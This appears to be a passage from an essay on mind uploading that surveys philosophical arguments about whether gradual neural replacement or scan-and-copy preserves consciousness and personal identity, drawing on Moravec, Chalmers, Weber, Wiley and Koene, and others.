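Even with a perfect duplicate, Chalmers's argument works only if it is implausible that a rational person could be as wrong as Joe. Some blind people sincerely insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as Chalmers's own. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports an objection from Ned Block. If Joe's introspection gets nearly everything wrong, it is natural to say that it is malfunctioning. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a mind with the right functional organization must be healthy, and that assumption is too close to what he is trying to prove.

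The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made a similar objection to the switch in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010). He does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real difference if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same before and after. According to Mogensen, Chalmers originally thought the switching argument was stronger than the fading argument, but by 2010 he preferred the fading argument.

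Mogensen's own reply grants Chalmers's claim about introspection. Suppose that a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the activity must be in brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still brain activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, Joe never sees tepid pink. It is indeterminate whether he is having any experience, and if he is, it is the original vivid one. So nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what they are experiencing.

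This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires each part of an experience to be conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Otherwise a surgeon could replace just the visual areas and produce somebody who was conscious, blind and unaware of the blindness. Chalmers accepts a version of this second requirement, with some caveats. Others reject it because they think local activity in the visual areas can be conscious by itself. But introspection may not be able to detect such activity, which would undermine Chalmers's argument in a different way.

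Mogensen shows that someone who believes consciousness requires brain tissue can answer Chalmers without accepting a case like Joe's, but does not show that the belief is true. If it is, Moravec's patient could test every layer, honestly find no difference for as long as they were definitely conscious, and no longer be conscious by the end.

### Moravec's answer to Searle

In a 1999 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, Searle returned to his best-known argument, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He understands none of it, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Moravec (1999) replied in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Moravec saw the man as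 a cog in a vast paper machine and held that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

Moravec then explained inner experience by arguing that observers attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that behaves enough like a person, along with the ability to make such attributions. A machine with that ability can attribute feelings to itself, whatever anyone else thinks, and according to Moravec this gives it an inner life of its own.

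On this account, Joe cannot be wrong about seeing vivid red, because seeing it is nothing more than attributing it to himself. Likewise, Moravec's patient stays conscious as long as the simulation keeps making the same attributions. But Searle asked whether a machine that attributes pain to itself is actually in pain, and Moravec mostly assumes that it is. His remark that the idea feels natural to computer scientists is weak support for it.

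Moravec also accepted that, under a complicated enough interpretation, the moving particles in a rock contain a conscious mind, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had found impossible to believe. Moravec answered that we could never work out such an interpretation, so these minds do not affect us, and that an idea can be counterintuitive without being false. If he is right, the patient's consciousness does not depend on the surgeon's careful matching of signals, which determines only whether other people can still find the patient.

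### A mind still needs a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's operation, which struck her as a nightmare. She asked how anyone could believe that a mind could leave its body, or that consciousness would be unchanged in an entirely different medium. She traced the belief to the habit of treating information as separate from whatever carries it, a habit that spread with postwar cybernetics. Her objection applies even if computers can be conscious, because the robot's experience might be quite unlike the patient's.

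Moravec had already conceded part of this. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he wrote that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and that a human mind in a computer would need a robot body or a simulated one. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he wrote more bluntly that "humans need a sense of body." His example of a truly bodiless mind was a chess program, which contains no information about physical pieces or boards.

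In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimated that a human brain could fit into 10^15 bits, and that a body and its surroundings might take a thousand times more. He expected uploaded people to compete with artificial intelligences for memory and computing time, and to do badly, like someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. They would be tempted to save memory and computing time, first by simulating only the details they noticed, and later by replacing some of their innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. He wrote that the resulting bodiless mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human," and in 1995 he said that it would have become an AI. He also suggested that people who converted themselves into robots should give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth.

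Moravec agreed that a human mind depends on a body, but thought an imitation body would be enough. The historian Michael Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that the imitation would need hormones, hunger, disease and lapses of memory, as well as parents, friends and enemies. A sufficiently detailed simulation might include all of these. But the surgeon in *Mind Children* never examines anything below the brainstem, and so has no record of the glands and gut that acted on the patient's brain.

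## Whether gradual replacement is better than copying: the debate to 2026

By the mid-1990s, advocates of uploading had made Moravec's operation one of their standard methods and named it after him. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, Strout (1994) described a surgeon whose hand branches into billions of tiny fingers, and left out the trial period and the patient's button. He called the operation a neat idea but wrote that "the complications here boggle the mind." Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine Extropy the same year, was about the world uploads would create.

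Later versions of the method worked on one cell at a time. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, called "nanotransfer" the most widely discussed form of gradual replacement. In this procedure, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place and moves on to the next.

Moravec's pattern-identity theory gives no reason to prefer gradual replacement to copying. If a person is a pattern, an instant copy preserves the person just as well, as Moravec accepted. Many people who would refuse to be scanned and copied would consider a gradual operation like his, because there is no moment when one person stops and another starts. Anyone who thinks the gradual operation is safer needs a different theory of identity.

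In his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), Kurzweil argued that a copy of him would not be him, since he might not even know that it existed. Making the copy and then destroying the original would therefore be "the end of me." But he thought this was "entirely equivalent" to replacing him gradually, and if it is, gradual replacement would also be the end of him.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil has since raised the possibility that one consciousness might "somehow encompass all copies". That would remove the dilemma but is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, because if he can be unaware that a copy exists, it is unclear in what sense he shares its consciousness.

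### A hundred small steps

Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, but he does not think this settles whether it would be the same person as the original. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same kind of experiences and still be a different person.

Chalmers then gives one argument that a person would not survive an upload and one that they would. In the first, a machine uploads Dave without harming his brain, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's friends and possessions, because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. Killing BioDave would not seem to turn DigiDave into Dave. So if the upload had destroyed Dave's brain, Dave would have died. The possible replies are the same as for Moravec's two receivers, and he thinks Parfit's is the best.

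In the second argument, surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain with an equivalent silicon circuit every month for 100 months. Let Dave₀ be the original Dave and Daveₙ the person after n months:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second line is true because numerical identity is transitive, so an opponent has to find a month in which Dave stops existing. Chalmers would then divide that month's work into smaller and smaller steps, until the opponent had to say that replacing one neuron can kill somebody. If so, the daily death of neurons might already be killing us.

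The obvious objection is that harmless steps can add up to a serious loss. Suppose survival comes in degrees, and each month preserves 99 percent of what was left the month before. No single month would be alarming, but after 100 months only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, would remain. Chalmers replies that it is not clear why we should think Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving throughout. If he were dying, Chalmers adds, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would be slowly killing us too. This reply is good against someone who cares about particular atoms but weaker against someone who cares about living tissue, because ordinary replacement leaves a living brain and the surgeons do not. For that opponent, the steps also get larger, since the first month removes one percent of Dave's living brain, the fifty-first removes two percent of what is left, and the last removes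 whatever remains.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, makes a similar objection with Lego. He thinks he could survive having one percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but would not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Weir argues that Lego's inability to function like neurons matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers is trying to prove.

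Chalmers also has an argument that does not depend on the size of the steps. If Dave is awake while his neurons are replaced a few at a time, there will be a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and Chalmers considers that an extremely strong reason to think there is a single person. This fits Moravec's patient well. But Weir reports a reply by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that someone may be conscious at every moment of the operation without it being the same person throughout. If a "continuous" stream means one that belongs to one person, we do not know that the stream is continuous.

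They are right about the logic, but it is hard to say what the change of owner would consist of if nobody could detect it from inside or outside. The same change might already have happened to any of us.

Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading will convince most people once their friends and relatives have been through it and seem unchanged. That may be true, but as Corabi and Schneider point out, people would also accept a replica they could not tell from the original.

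### From slow to instant

If Dave survives an operation lasting 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one lasting a few hours. Chalmers imagines shortening the operation to minutes, then seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. Instant replacement looks very much like destroying Dave and starting a copy, and by the BioDave argument he would not survive that. At least one of the arguments, the one for surviving gradual replacement or the BioDave argument, must therefore be wrong.

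Chalmers leans toward survival in both cases, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind. He thinks the best way to resist the speeding-up argument is to say that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. The ship of Theseus is plausibly still the same ship after its crew replaces its planks over many years, while an identical ship built from scratch is plausibly a new one.

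Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this compromise. They assume both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They then connect the methods through an intermediate procedure, in which a tiny device learns the behavior of each neuron and a master switch replaces all the neurons at once.

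They first compare this instant replacement with scan-and-copy. Both procedures move a person's mental functions, though by different distances. Scan-and-copy may build the new brain across the room, while a replacement device's center would be roughly 10 to 100 microns from its neuron's, since the two cannot occupy the same place. Any limit on how far the functions could safely move would be arbitrary.

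Wiley and Koene add that these tiny displacements total hundreds or thousands of kilometers over a whole brain. This is a bad argument, because adding the displacements together does not make any of them larger. But they do not need it, because it is hard to believe that a patient's life depends on where the new brain is, and in Moravec's operation the computer is outside the skull from the start.

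Wiley and Koene then compare instant replacement with slow replacement. Even a procedure that ran day and night for 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons per second, and one that took 24 hours would have to replace a million per second. On the same figures, Chalmers's 100-month procedure would replace about 330 per second. If patients survive at low speeds and die at high ones, there must be either an exact speed at which survival fails or a range in which the result is a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, since the finished brains would be identical. They conclude that speed is irrelevant, so patients survive either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither. They favor the view that patients survive both, and say that a person whose original brain is left intact splits in two.

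The argument fails when it compares speeds, because identical brains can have different histories and numerical identity depends on history, as Olson's example of a replica of the Rosetta Stone shows. No test could tell a perfect replica from the original stone, so the example also counts against Wiley and Koene's claim that we should not believe in a difference that no test of the finished brain could reveal.

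Wiley and Koene also deny that their argument resembles the paradox of the heap, because everybody agrees that a mound of sand differs from a single grain, whereas nobody has established that slow and instant replacement differ. That is true, but the heap still shows that two things can differ even when tiny steps connect them with no sharp boundary. Wiley and Koene therefore need another reason to think that speed is irrelevant, and their opponents need a reason to think that it matters.

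### Why speed might matter

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber holds, like Olson, that ordinary objects can survive a gradual replacement of all their parts but not a sudden one.

Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. A car is in the garage this morning partly because it was there last night. When a few new parts join many old ones, the old parts still cause most of the object's later states, and after a while the new parts count as old too.

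Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part becomes old after three units of time. If we replace one part per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment and the level of immanent causation is 97 percent. At five parts per unit it is 85 percent, and at ten it is 70 percent. Replacing r parts per unit gives 100 − 3r percent, until the level reaches zero. Replacing all the parts at once reduces it to zero.

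Gradual replacement turns the same brain from tissue into silicon, whereas instant replacement destroys that brain and starts another. Many philosophers think a person survives only while the same physical system keeps supporting their mental life. If they are right, a patient could survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy.

This is a good answer to Wiley and Koene, although Weber does not say how long a chip would take to become an established part of a brain. If it took a month, most proposed operations would be too fast, but if it took a second, an operation lasting a few minutes might be slow enough. Weber also accepts that some speeds would produce borderline cases, in which it is indeterminate whether the patient has survived. He thinks we find this hard to believe because we imagine our own futures from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline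 case of having an experience.

Moravec's patient does fairly well by this standard. The surgeon replaces a fraction of a percent of the brain at a time, and each simulation works in the brain during the button trials before it takes over permanently. Weber's argument would still have to apply to a computer connected to the brain by a cable, not only to chips inside the head.

After the operation, the patient would still undergo scan-and-copy if their computer broke and another one loaded the backup, or if they traveled to another planet by laser. On Weber's view, the patient would survive the surgery and then die on the first trip. A patient who chose the operation because it was gradual would have to stay in one machine and give up most of what Moravec had promised.

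Weber notes that even people who think we are biological organisms might accept gradual replacement, because the rest of the organism can stay alive. This reasoning does not apply to Moravec's patient, whose body dies when the robot surgeon withdraws its hand.

Gradual replacement does not entirely avoid the problem of duplicates either. Wiley and Koene point out that the procedure need not destroy the original brain. If Moravec's surgeon kept every layer alive instead of sucking it away, and reassembled the layers afterwards, there would be a robot and a living brain, both with the patient's memories. Weber's reasoning seems to favor the robot, since its computer took over from the working brain without a break. But the living brain would be made of the patient's own cells, and many people would think it was the patient.

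### What the patient wants

Weir thinks advocates of uploading rely on two incompatible views of personal identity. On the intuitive view, whether a future person is you is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, which probably requires something like an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, personal identity is only continuity of mind or body, and whether a future person is you sometimes has no definite answer.

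Advocates use the revisionary view to argue that you can survive as a computer because you are only a pattern. But they also promise that you personally will escape death, and Parfit argued that if the revisionary view is true, it should not matter to you whether the future person is you. Weir accuses the advocates of "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch". He does not discuss Moravec, but the charge fits him, since he promised survival and also described all development as death and new birth.

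The philosopher Ernest Sosa answers Parfit that somebody who loves cubes should not stop loving them on learning that they are merely six-sided solids with square faces. Weir replies that somebody who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness may well lose interest on learning that it is ordinary purple quartz. Which comparison is better depends on why people want to survive. Many people who have never believed in souls still want to be alive next year, so Weir's argument seems to weaken the way mind transfer is promoted more than it weakens the wish to survive.

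Weir also argues that people who value continuity should want as much of it as possible, and so should avoid radical changes. This gives Moravec's patients a reason to be careful about trading memories with strangers, but no reason to prefer the surgery to a scan, because a perfect scan would preserve just as much of their psychology. The intuitive view does not favor the surgery either, because if the patient has a soul, nobody knows at which layer of the surgery it would leave.

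Philosophers are mostly pessimistic about uploading. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 27 percent of 1,016 respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is survival, 54 percent chose death, and 19 percent gave other answers. The question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual. Some of the pessimists may doubt that a computer could have a mind, since 67 percent of those who answered a question about Searle's Chinese room said that the room does not understand. A larger share, 35 percent, chose survival for teletransportation, which produces another biological body, while 40 percent chose death.

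People interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) are more receptive to uploading. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years from now, after a destructive upload, as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling.

### Mortal computation

Wang (2026) argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that even the slowest operation would fail. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can run on any suitable machine, whereas a mortal computation depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails. Wang thinks consciousness is a mortal computation because a brain constantly uses energy to maintain itself, adjusts throughout life to its own physical peculiarities, and eventually wears out. On this view, an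 upload without these features would be pointless because it would not be conscious, while an upload with them would have its own consciousness rather than the original person's.

On this view, gradual replacement still involves a break and only makes it harder to notice. A chip might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but the neuron also depends on its own chemistry and on the blood vessels and support cells around it, and the chip would not keep adjusting as the neuron would. Wang considers the objection that brains replace their own material all the time. He answers that a healthy brain does this itself and preserves its own system of regulation, whereas engineers would replace that system.

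The argument is most effective against Moravec, who wanted a mind that could move to any computer. It is less convincing against chips that repair themselves and adapt to their neighbors over many years. Such chips might become part of the brain's own system of regulation, and Wang does not show that being manufactured would prevent this. His evidence that consciousness is mortal is also rather indirect. He notes that the brain uses much less energy under deep anesthesia, but so does a computer when it is idle, and its programs can still run on another machine.

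Neuroscience is a long way from testing either copying or gradual replacement on a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simulation in 2024 that correctly predicted the roles of many neurons in feeding and grooming, but its simulated neurons were highly simplified and did not learn. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to a few lobster neurons and restored their normal rhythm, which is very far from replacing a layer of cortex.

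Copying may even have a technical advantage. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that 312 surveyed neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a lasting physical basis but disagreed about what it is. If memories are stored in the brain's fine structure, a surgeon who mainly watches signals could miss any memory the patient did not use during the test, while a sufficiently detailed scan of a preserved brain might capture it.
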